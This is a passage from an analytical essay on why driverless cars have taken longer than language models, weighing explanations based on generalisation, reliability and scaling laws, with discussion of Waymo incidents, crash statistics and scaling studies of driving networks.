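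Several of the failures in 2026 involved familiar situations and objects. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars over highway construction zones, according to Sullivan's *As AI enteres the real world* (2026). There were six cases in April of cars in Phoenix driving past signs for closed ramps, and seven in May of cars in San Francisco driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. Sullivan remarks that construction is hardly rare on highways. An L.A. Times column, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), reports other recalls over flooded roads, chains, gates and telephone poles. A federal regulator made a similar complaint in July, writing that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

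These failures fit Marcus's general view that the systems generalise badly, but not his emphasis on novelty. People who have seen a few road closures can recognise most others. If a car has encountered thousands and still misreads one, either it hasn't learned what closures have in common or another part of the system, such as the map or a hand-written rule, failed. None of these reports shows which. More training doesn't always help either, since Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some problems persisted after a software fix.

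Marcus also expected wide deployment to end in accidents, but the evidence is against him. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious.

Marcus's sensible person at the parade stops when unsure. A car that does the same usually turns a dangerous surprise into a nuisance, but not always. One Waymo strayed onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use and stopped in a lane. A driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. On the Fourth of July in San Francisco, Waymos blocked junctions as a crowd tried to go home, and some people were stuck for over three hours. At least two cars also drove over exploding fireworks. A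 person would have understood both situations, so Marcus has a point about reasoning, even though the cars have been much safer than he feared.

### The same premise, opposite forecasts

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks nobody knows how to close the gap. Her *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency and generalisation among six basic science problems on which she thinks language models have made no progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can think and learn as competently as a person.) Her example is MuZero, a program that plays 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without further training. "No progress" is too strong, because language models can learn a notation from one example, though none has shown that it can learn to drive that way.

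Bouchard (2025), in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, supports this with a remark by Drago Anguelov, a vice-president at Waymo. In 2021 he said that making machine learning reliable where there are almost no examples was "still an open research problem". Waymo therefore combined learning with rules and knowledge from human experts. Bouchard also suspects that Waymo's engineers give every neighbourhood a lot of individual attention, though she has seen no definite confirmation.

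She once had high hopes for Tesla, which had more driving data than anyone else, and she now regards its slow progress as proof that scale doesn't work. But Tesla scaled up its data while keeping the network small enough to run in the car. Its record is evidence against relying on more driving data alone, and Knoche would have predicted that slow progress.

When Bouchard's essay appeared in December 2025, she could ask why, if the company had solved driving, it ran only about 2,000 cars and planned to build only about 2,000 more in 2026. By the summer, the fleet was close to that target. The expansion to 15 areas makes it less likely that each new street needs much special treatment, but it doesn't show how much work engineers still do. Bouchard doesn't seem to have softened her view of AI in general. In October 2026 she published a post called *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman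 AI*.

Byrnes agrees with her that today's language models won't grow into AGI and that a new idea is necessary. Knoche had described their conclusions as nearly opposite, but changed the wording after Byrnes objected that they sounded compatible. They do differ on how soon AGI might arrive. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm could need so little computing that one consumer graphics card could even train it, and that superintelligence may therefore seem to come from nowhere. His median guess for AGI is somewhat later than 2032. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%.

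Byrnes pointed out that language models were the subject of a few obscure papers in 2018, and that seven years later they could pass exams that had looked out of reach. He suggested that another new approach might progress as fast. Bouchard replied that language models still aren't AGI after those seven years, so the example, if anything, weakens his case. She also argued that nobody can predict the content of a discovery before making it.

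That last argument undermines her forecast. If nobody can say when the missing idea will come, it is hard to be almost certain that it won't come within seven years. Byrnes's example also has a weakness, because he chose an approach that succeeded, and most obscure papers lead nowhere. His hope of training on one graphics card also depends on separate claims about how much computing the brain does. A learner driver's 20 hours can't settle those claims, because they measure how much a person practices, not how much computing the brain does with that practice.

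## The case that the obstacle is reliability, not learning

Suppose a chatbot and a driverless car each make a bad mistake once in a thousand attempts. The chatbot's user can notice the bad answer and ask again, but the car's passenger can't undo a mistake at a junction. People who hold the third view think this difference explains most of the delay. They think networks learned to drive about as well as they learned to write, but that level of skill was good enough to sell only for writing.

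The same difference separates driver assistance from a driverless car. A system that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles can do nearly all the work with an attentive person at the wheel, and people will pay for it. Without that person, it would make about 700 such mistakes in a lifetime's worth of driving, so nobody could responsibly run it as a taxi. If engineers cut the mistakes tenfold, the taxi service still couldn't open, and an outsider would see no progress. A language model, by contrast, gains value with each improvement because its users keep checking its work.

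### How reliable drivers are

In 2022, Vance made a rough comparison between the reliability of human drivers and that of AI models. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Redwood Research, a laboratory studying the worst-case behaviour of AI, had made its text-generating models about 99.997% reliable, or one failure in 33,000. By this estimate, the models' failures were about 300,000 times more frequent than drivers' fatal decisions. Vance blames the way researchers measure progress. A standard test of reading handwritten digits has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a model that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999999% reliable.

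Readers objected to the arithmetic, arguing that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile because the next decision can correct most mistakes. If a fatal crash requires five mistakes in a row, and the driver makes each one 1% of the time, the chance of all five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. A driver who is right 99% of the time could therefore reach Vance's figure.

The calculation works only if the mistakes are independent, and a network's mistakes often aren't. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that misidentifying an object in one video frame may do no harm, while misidentifying it in several consecutive frames can be dangerous. They treat such runs of errors as much rarer than single errors. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a network that fails to recognise an overturned lorry in one frame will probably fail in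 the next, and the extra frames add little chance of correcting the mistake.

Caution can also make up for poor recognition, as it does for Marcus's driver at an unfamiliar parade. One of Vance's readers thought a digit-reading network could reach six or seven nines of accuracy if it gave no answer for the most confusing 0.2% of images. Another doubted it, since estimating a network's uncertainty is still a research problem. A self-driving taxi would have to slow or stop in every uncertain case, which might make it safe but too slow to compete.

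Vance's estimate of a gap of five orders of magnitude is probably too high, since it compares single outputs of a network with the results of a driver who can correct mistakes. Some of that driver's reliability also comes from the design of roads and cars. But the broader point about reliability still holds, and it applies to language too. Vance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where one offensive remark could become a news story. The language model there couldn't generate any text. People had to approve every spoken line in advance and build it in by hand.

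### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that demonstrations of anything no longer impress him. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy had what he remembers as a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of the cars that became Waymo's, and he thought then that the product was very close.

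He calls what comes after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines, or about two years for each.

At that pace, a company starting from a demonstration that works 90% of the time would need roughly seven to ten years to match the crash rate of American drivers. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) uses a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which is one crash in about 105,000 trips if a trip is five miles long. That is five nines, four more than the demonstration has. Matching the human death rate, at one death in 18 million trips, would take roughly ten to sixteen years. These periods are close to how long driverless cars have actually taken, but the match is weak evidence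 because Karpathy was recalling his experience and didn't say what his percentages measured.

His rule also fits badly with the scaling law for language. That law has an exponent of about a third, so each additional nine of reliability would require a network 1,000 times larger, far larger than Tesla could have fitted in its cars. Either rare failures fall much faster than average error, or the gains came from better data and engineering. The second explanation supports the reliability view, because it means a team can make a car far more dependable without a huge network or a new theory of learning.

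It is less certain that each nine costs the same. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng expected the cost of handling a dangerous event to rise steeply as the event became rarer. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which describes a driving simulator made from dashcam videos, explains that rare scenes become more and more expensive to collect because each extra hour of driving mostly records common ones. Progress could still be steady if better tools offset the rising cost, but only for as long as the tools kept improving.

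Patel objected on different grounds, suggesting that much of the decade was spent getting cars to see reliably and to have enough common sense to understand, for instance, a person waving traffic down the road. Models trained on internet text and images now have these abilities, he argued, so the next machines should take less time to develop. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability new machines would get from such models, which still make many mistakes. If Patel is right, though, much of the delay was a learning problem that models trained at scale have since helped to solve.

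Karpathy said production software needs to be reliable just as driving does, because one mistake can leak millions of people's personal records, while a casual coding project can fail harmlessly. The reliability view can therefore be tested outside driving. If it is right, automation should be slow wherever mistakes do serious harm and are hard to undo, even if the skill is easy to learn.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

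A car could already be safe enough without anyone being able to show it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, worked out how much driving the proof would take. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs a run so long that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

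(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. When Kalra and Paddock calculated this, Google had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

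This version of the test needs the fewest miles because it allows no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none, so it would usually fail. A fairer test allows some deaths and compares the rates. The last column of the table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

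| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if none occur | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Less severe outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Injuries, for example, happen about 71 times as often as deaths, so the same statistical test needs about 1/71 as many miles. Waymo's 200 million miles are already enough for the injury and crash tests, but not for either test of deaths.

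Injury rates can be used to estimate death rates only if the ratio between them is the same for machines as for people. A car that brakes too readily might have many minor collisions and hardly any fatal ones, and the reverse could be true of a car that rarely hits anything but doesn't recognise an unusual hazard at full speed. The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain, since people don't report every minor crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported ones are included, twice the official rate. A company that recorded 250 crashes per 100 million miles for its fleet would look worse than human drivers by the official rate and much better by the estimate.

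The proof is also circular, because a company needs a large fleet to collect the miles and the public's trust to run one. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. She concluded that the true test would be wide deployment, which might never happen if the standards were too strict. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in wide use would also learn faster.

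These statistics also make the argument about scale harder to settle. Suppose a company's cars ran a much larger network and killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the company would need roughly 1.1 billion miles of driving to show it. Each major software change would also raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted.

Simulators can shorten testing. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous behaviour more common and then correct for the change. If other cars cut in 1,000 times more often than on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the testers know how often people really cut in. According to the 2022 version of Liu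 and Feng's paper, the estimates can also become very unstable as the number of variables grows, so most such tests cover short scenes with few vehicles.

### Why average skill can rise while rare failures persist

Suppose that in one of every million moments on the road, perhaps when a child runs out from behind a van, a poor reaction by a self-driving car means a crash. In the rest, it means only a jerky stop or a missed gap in traffic. The first version of the software reacts badly in 1% of the ordinary moments and crashes in half of the critical ones. After a year of work, the company has cut the ordinary mistakes to 0.1%, but the software still crashes in half of the critical moments.

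Total mistakes per million moments have fallen from about 10,000 to about 1,000, so the average score has risen from 99% to 99.9%. But the car is no safer, because it still crashes once in two million moments. If the company had instead halved the crashes and left the ordinary mistakes alone, the car would be much safer, but the average would have changed by only a quarter of a mistake per million moments, which no ordinary benchmark would detect.

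Training on randomly drawn moments has the same weakness. If one moment in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 has about one chance in a thousand of containing a critical one. Liu and Feng call the resulting difficulty the curse of rarity. Each training step averages over a batch to estimate which way to adjust the network's parameters. If only critical moments carry useful information about safety, the ordinary ones add random noise that cancels out on average but is much larger than the signal in any one batch. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, leaving out the ordinary moments reduces the variance of the estimate by at least a factor of one divided by the critical share, which is a million in this example.

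Failures also become rarer as a car improves, so a car that is ten times safer has to drive ten times as far to produce the same number of failures to learn from. Researchers have methods for training networks on unbalanced data, but Liu and Feng say that these work for ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

Critical moments are rare, but at 100 moments a mile, the 10 billion miles driven by Tesla's customers would contain about a million of them. The company has to find them. Liu and Feng explained in 2022 that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it learns by comparing what went wrong with what went right. Tesla has proposed looking for moments when its software would have acted differently from the human driver, but it has published no details.

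### Whether this is a separate view

Real-world tasks such as driving demand high reliability, and proving it is slow, whichever theory of learning is correct. The claim that learning isn't the obstacle is more doubtful. If larger networks also fail less in rare situations, the reliability view becomes a version of the scale view in which driving needs more scale than writing does. If they improve only in common situations, the method is missing something, as Byrnes and Marcus think. The reliability view is a separate explanation only if careful engineering keeps cutting the failure rate tenfold at a bearable cost, with networks of about the present size and similar methods.

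Liu and Feng suggest three remedies, which divide along similar lines. The first is to collect or generate more rare events and train on them, which a believer in scale would welcome. The second is to improve generalisation and reasoning so that a car needs as few examples as a learner driver. They think large language and vision models may help with this, so scale might provide even the remedy that sounds most like a missing method. The third is to use engineering to make dangerous moments less common, for example with formal rules for defensive driving or sensors built into the road, which would help whatever the network had learned.

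To test whether larger networks handle unfamiliar situations better, a company could remove every recording of certain rare situations, such as animals on the road or washed-out lane markings, and train networks of several sizes on the rest. It would then run closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next, on both ordinary driving and the missing situations. If failures fell at a similar rate in both as the networks grew, scale would be improving judgement in general. If ordinary failures fell tenfold and the others hardly changed, the larger networks would only be getting better at the kinds of situations in their training data.

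Companies constantly repair their driving systems, and another clue is whether each repair also helps in other scenes. *SPHINX* (2026) warns that retraining a car on artificial rare scenes may fix those scenes without correcting the underlying weakness. Two simulated crashes can look alike even though one car recognised a pedestrian too late and the other was attending to an irrelevant part of the road. The march of nines could speed up if teaching a car about flooded streets also made it better with burst water mains and fallen trees, but if every fix helped only with its own case, engineers would have to keep finding cases one by one. Road works are a good place to check whether fixes carry over. *Dash2Sim* describes them as combining rare objects, layouts and behaviour, so even this familiar kind of scene can contain a new combination.

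The reliability view also implies that failures should cluster in difficult or unusual situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found only partial support for this. The most frequent failures came when a car switched from waiting to going, a rare moment that requires precise judgement of distances and speeds. But all four AI driving programs also failed in cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in one or two types of scenario. End-to-end programs had many more of these failures than modular ones. The tests didn't establish why, and a larger network might remove such errors. If it didn't, rarity would not explain them well, and neither would an unusually high safety standard, since a competent driver would have had room to spare.

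## Whether a larger driving model can make up for less data

Knoche and Patel both rely on the Chinchilla formula for language models, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), but they draw opposite conclusions from it about whether size can replace data. Several groups have since measured how driving networks improve with size and data. The largest of those networks had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the 32 trillion or more that Knoche has in mind.

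### How much data unlimited parameters would save

Call the error, or loss, L and its floor E. The formula is then:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. Let r be the size term, A/Nᵅ, divided by the data term, B/Dᵝ.

If an unlimited network removes the size term, the data term can grow to 1 + r times its previous value without raising the loss. The data term is proportional to 1/Dᵝ, so a developer could divide the data by

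saving = (1 + r)^(1/β)

If a developer has chosen the best network size for a fixed compute budget, r equals β/α. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on that budget a network that is 1% larger gets about 1% less data. The larger network cuts the size term by α percent, and the lost data raises the data term by β percent. At the best size these two changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term.

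The original paper's exponents, reprinted in *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025), are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published constants did not fit it. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its constants enough to bias the predictions. Their refit gives about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both.

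| Fit | r at the best size | Data saving at the best size | Data saving if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla constants | 0.8 | 8.5 times | 600 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.1 | 7 times | 130 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1 | 7 times | 160 times |

Patel's tenfold limit comes from the case in the middle column. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes a model of the best size for its training budget and adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. He is right about such a model, since all three fits give a factor between 7 and 9. The driving gap is at least 1,000 times, so even an infinitely large network would leave more than a hundredfold unexplained.

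### Networks that are too small for their data

Patel's limit doesn't apply to every network, because the calculation behind it assumes that the developer can choose the network's size. If a car's computer fixes the size, r rises as the company adds data. At r = 5, an unlimited network would save 130 to 600 times as much data, which would explain a large part of the gap.

These larger savings are less impressive than they look, because they come mainly from avoiding waste. To reach r = 5, a company must have trained its network on about 70 times the best amount of data for its size by the refit, or about 630 times by the original constants. Most of that data made little difference because the network was too small to benefit from it. To match the small network's loss, an unlimited network would still need between half and all of the best amount of data for the small one. If the small network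 drives badly, the large one has to do better than match it, which requires a smaller data term and therefore more data.

In the earlier rough check, Knoche's two years of driving were enough only if r was at least 6. The fitted exponents give an r of about 4 with the original constants and about 8 with the refit. Nobody has published r for a deployed driving system.

Driving data may also follow different exponents from text. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate short driving videos from a single starting frame. They used more than 200 training runs and 11 network sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The exponent was 0.21 for size and averaged 0.74 for training exposure, which is the number of clips the network sees, including repeats. With these values, the formula gives a saving of about 8 times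 at the best size, close to the figure for language. But at r = 5 the saving is only 11 times, and Knoche's forecast would need an r of about 80. The saving is limited because, with a steep data exponent, cutting the data raises the loss quickly.

That calculation combines two separate fits and counts repeated clips as data, so it can't establish how much real driving a network needs. The experiment does show directly that a larger network can make up for less training. After fitting their curves, Besnier and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter network on about 12 million clips, and its loss came within 3.6% of their prediction. The 1.1-billion-parameter network would have needed more than ten times as much additional training to approach the same loss.

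They also tested how much distinct footage a 135-million-parameter network needed. When they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated it to keep the total exposure the same, the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Ordinary driving seems to be so repetitive that a network of that size can learn nearly as much from a hundredth of it. But the loss is an average, so it is hardly affected by the rare scenes that cause crashes and is a poor measure of how well the network handles them.

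All these savings also depend on the formula's shape. It adds separate terms for model size and data, and a formula in which the two interact could give a higher or lower limit. *Skaling* (2026) tried such a formula on language models. On one full set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that different choices in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The Chinchilla formula has proved dependable for choosing a model's size, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on that choice. Estimating the limit for an infinite network requires extrapolating much further, and applying exponents from language models to driving adds another guess.

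### Waymo's experiment

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on the planning part of a driving system. The Waymo researchers had recordings of the company's safety drivers covering 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven manually. They trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters.

Each network gets five seconds of a traffic scene and predicts the next eleven. Other software first turns the sensor readings into road lines, traffic-light states and the positions and speeds of road users, so the network doesn't process camera images. It then works much like a language model, except that it chooses small movements instead of words, and does so for eight road users at once. Training raises the probability it gives to the movements they actually made.

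The researchers set seven compute budgets and trained networks of several sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more examples. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which they found by fitting a parabola. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. The first language-model scaling law, from 2020, gave size even more weight, with exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The Chinchilla paper later recommended increasing size and data at about the same rate.

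Waymo's exponents imply an r of about 1.4 at the best size. The paper doesn't give β, but with the values of 0.28 to 0.37 found for language models, an unlimited network would cut the data needed by a factor of 11 to 24. That is somewhat more than Patel allows but far less than 1,000. The fitting method adds uncertainty too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a recent paper on systematic biases in parabola fits of this kind.

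The loss at the best model size fell as a power law as compute increased. But the points curved upwards slightly at the largest budgets, and a power law that levels off at a floor fitted them better. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor comes partly from their limited data, overlaps between training examples and the simplified description of each scene. If so, a richer input would lower it. If the floor instead reflects how unpredictable people are, more scale will not remove it, although a car may be able to drive safely without predicting everyone exactly.

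The researchers also ran closed-loop tests. In each 30-second simulation, the network generated 128 possible futures ten times a second. The software chose one that was close to the average of the others, giving a small bonus for progress, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and the rest was controlled by simulated drivers that reacted to the car. A run failed if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

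The number of failures fell as pretraining compute rose, and the curve resembled the one for the loss. This is the best evidence in the study for the scale view, because it links an easy measurement on recordings to how the model drives. It is weaker evidence about safety, because waiting too long at a junction counted as a failure just as hitting somebody did, and the combined count doesn't show how quickly collisions alone declined. The fitted curve again includes a floor, here a level of failures that more compute would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that their range of compute budgets was too narrow to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

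To get more data without more human driving, the researchers trained networks only on the other road users in the recordings, then tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of recorded Waymo driving. A fleet passes far more drivers than it employs, so this method could supply a lot of data. All the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, though, and footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

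### Why the best networks were so small

At the same training compute, the best driving network had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Waymo's researchers could choose any network size, and they got better results by training a modest network on more driving than by training a larger one on less. This suggests that the driving networks were not short of parameters. Even the largest one, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would take up about 59 megabytes, or about 1/270 of the memory in Tesla's Hardware 4, so memory can't be what limits a planner of this size.

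Baniodeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which has much to do with the car's computer. Most driving is going straight, so a network needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres. Driving may also depend more on spatial reasoning than on stored facts, which language models need some of their parameters to hold.

The result is weaker evidence against Knoche's own proposal, which assumes little data and unlimited money. The best size is the one that gets the lowest loss for a given training budget, and someone with little data and unlimited money would choose a much larger network. The best size also grows with the data. Tesla's customers have driven about 1,800 times as many miles as Waymo's recordings cover. If all those miles were worth training on, and the best size rose only in proportion from 118 million parameters, it would exceed 200 billion parameters.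 Tesla's computer has room for 32 billion at most. However, most of those miles are uneventful, so a company has little reason to use them all.

The study also leaves out perception, in which a network has to identify objects from millions of pixels and laser readings. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another Waymo project, studied perception by training networks of 25 million to 483 million parameters to draw boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The 50 million training examples came from 169,000 hours of driving.

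Larger networks did better at every amount of data, but their advantage shrank as the data increased. The Chinchilla formula predicts a constant advantage, so it does not fit these results well. The results partly support Knoche, because size helped most where data was scarce. But for a given amount of compute, a smaller network trained on more data beat a larger one trained on less. Li and colleagues enlarged only the central part of the network and took most of their labels from another network. Both choices may have hidden some of the benefit of scale.

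The perception findings therefore don't overturn Waymo's result, but both studies come from one company and use data that outsiders can't examine. Both also train networks to reproduce recorded answers, and a network that learned by trial and error might need to be a different size. Earlier findings were also mixed. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yao and others in which the largest networks overfitted, learning peculiarities of their training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

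### Training longer to run a smaller network

Because every car has to run the network, a company may prefer one smaller than the best size and train it longer to compensate. In the Chinchilla formula, shrinking the network increases the size term, so more data has to reduce the data term by the same amount to keep the loss constant. The table shows this trade-off, starting from a network of the best size. Each range runs from the result with the original constants to the result with the refitted ones.

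| Size of the network | Data needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best size | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.4 to 2.5 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| A quarter | 12 to 18 times | 3 to 4.5 times |
| An eighth | 800 times, or impossible | 100 times, or impossible |

Halving the network is worthwhile, since it halves the arithmetic in every car for about a quarter more training computation. But the extra training needed soon rises steeply as the network shrinks further. Below about a seventh of the best size by the refit, or a tenth by the original constants, the error due to size alone exceeds the old total, and no amount of data can compensate. This is the reverse of Patel's limit, which is that a larger network can make up for only so much missing data.

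The exchange also requires data the company may not have. Training repeatedly on old recordings can help for a while, as it did for the video networks, but it can't supply examples of a kind of road closure that nobody filmed.

A car can also get better predictions from a small network by running it more times on each scene. Baniodeh and colleagues had three networks of different sizes each produce between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for a scene, then grouped the results into six predictions. More samples made the predictions more accurate and covered more of what people might do. With enough samples, a small network could compete with a larger one that took fewer. Eventually the benefit levelled off, and beyond that point the larger network gave better predictions for the same amount of computation.

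Sampling suits a car whose computer is fast but short of memory, because every sample uses the same parameters. The car could also take fewer samples on an empty road and more at a crowded junction. The number of samples is limited because every prediction has to arrive in time to brake. Sampling is also less useful for the strangest events, because it practically never produces a future to which the network assigns almost no probability.

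A small network can also be trained to copy a larger one, an option the table doesn't cover. Li and colleagues used their best perception network to produce training targets for their smallest, which had 25 million parameters. After training on these targets and then on human labels, the small network scored 4.7% better than an identical one that had learned from human labels for the same number of steps. The experiment did not measure how much of the larger network's skill the small one kept in rare situations.

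### Where the gains level off

The Waymo planner gets its information from other software, so it can't show how a network that steers directly from camera images would scale. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested that design at the chip maker NVIDIA. They trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested on driving from places not used in training. The network received an image from the front camera, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn left", and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds.

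The network with 18.4 million parameters kept improving as its training data grew to 8,192 hours, but ever more slowly. Extending the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that reducing the error at the end of the path by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% reduction 29,000, and a 5% reduction 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because an earlier fit had predicted that about 4,800 hours would achieve a level of performance that actually took 8,192.

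By the researchers' fitted curve, about 93% of the error that remained at 8,192 hours of recordings would persist however much data was added. A curve fitted to one network can't show how much of that error comes from the network's limited size and how much would remain at any size. So the researchers enlarged the image-processing part, which brought the total to 31.5 million parameters. The larger network matched the smaller one's final error after about 3,000 hours, or 63% less data. For lane changes, which make up only 3% of the recordings, it needed 78% less.

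This is the clearest case of a larger driving network making up for less data. The larger network needed 2.7 times less data, while the language formula predicts that, at the best size, a network 1.7 times larger would need only about 1.6 times less. The smaller network probably had too few parameters, as Knoche's argument requires, although the two networks also differed in design. Both were tiny, so the experiment can't show whether the savings would continue at the network sizes a modern car can already hold.

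The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in a realistic simulator on two highway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The distance between failures levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator. The researchers report this plateau, although *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites their study as showing steady gains in both kinds of test.

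They blame it partly on a known weakness of learning by imitation. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Once the simulated car drifts, the network receives views unlike its training data, makes worse decisions and steers the car further off course. Recording more ordinary driving adds few of these examples, and making the network larger doesn't add any. Adding examples of recovery, or letting the network practise in a simulator, might help.

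Waymo's planner kept improving in simulation, perhaps because it had cleaner inputs and far more data. It also received simplified scenes, so it didn't have to cope with artificial images that looked slightly wrong. The two results are compatible, but a falling error on recordings led to better driving in only one of the two systems, so it can't be assumed to produce a better driver.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, 2026) examined what driving networks learned internally as the training data grew. They used up to 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, excluding scenes with traffic lights. In simulation, a policy trained by imitation improved with more data up to about 20,000 scenes, roughly 50 hours of driving, and then levelled off.

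A linear probe tested what information the network held about other vehicles. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the network's internal values to predict where a nearby vehicle will be one to four seconds later. If it does better than a classifier using the raw inputs, the network has extracted something useful about the future. For the imitation policy, this advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. With more data, the network got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it still didn't reliably pick out which of the close ones were getting closer.

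The policy's internal signal for the dangerous vehicle became strong only in the last second before a collision. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 metres in that time, so the information came too late to be of much use. The policy also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. It apparently depended on traffic as a cue for where to go. This effect weakened with more data but didn't disappear.

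The researchers then altered the network's internal values to change its prediction for one nearby vehicle. In some cases they corrected a mistake, and in others they made the vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path. The planned route changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, and in a similar share for two other networks. The planner could often respond sensibly given the right prediction, so at least part of the weakness was a failure to recognise the danger early enough.

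Byrnes could take the late warnings as a sign that these networks lack a proper understanding of traffic. Knoche could reply that Jeon and colleagues increased the data but not the size of the network, so a size limit could explain the plateau. Running the same probes on networks 10 and 100 times larger would help decide between these explanations. If the warning signal appeared two or three seconds before a collision, increasing the size would have provided some of the missing foresight. If it still appeared only in the last second, the training data or the method would be the more likely cause. The method clearly made some difference, since a policy trained by trial and error on at most 10,000 scenes collided far less often than the imitation policy, though it also recognised the danger late.

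## How much trial and error reinforcement learning needs

A car that learns by trial and error practices recovering from its mistakes, which it can't do by learning from recordings, but it usually needs an enormous amount of practice. In 2019, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 13,300 years of StarCraft II. No company could let cars that are just starting to learn practice on real streets for even a week.

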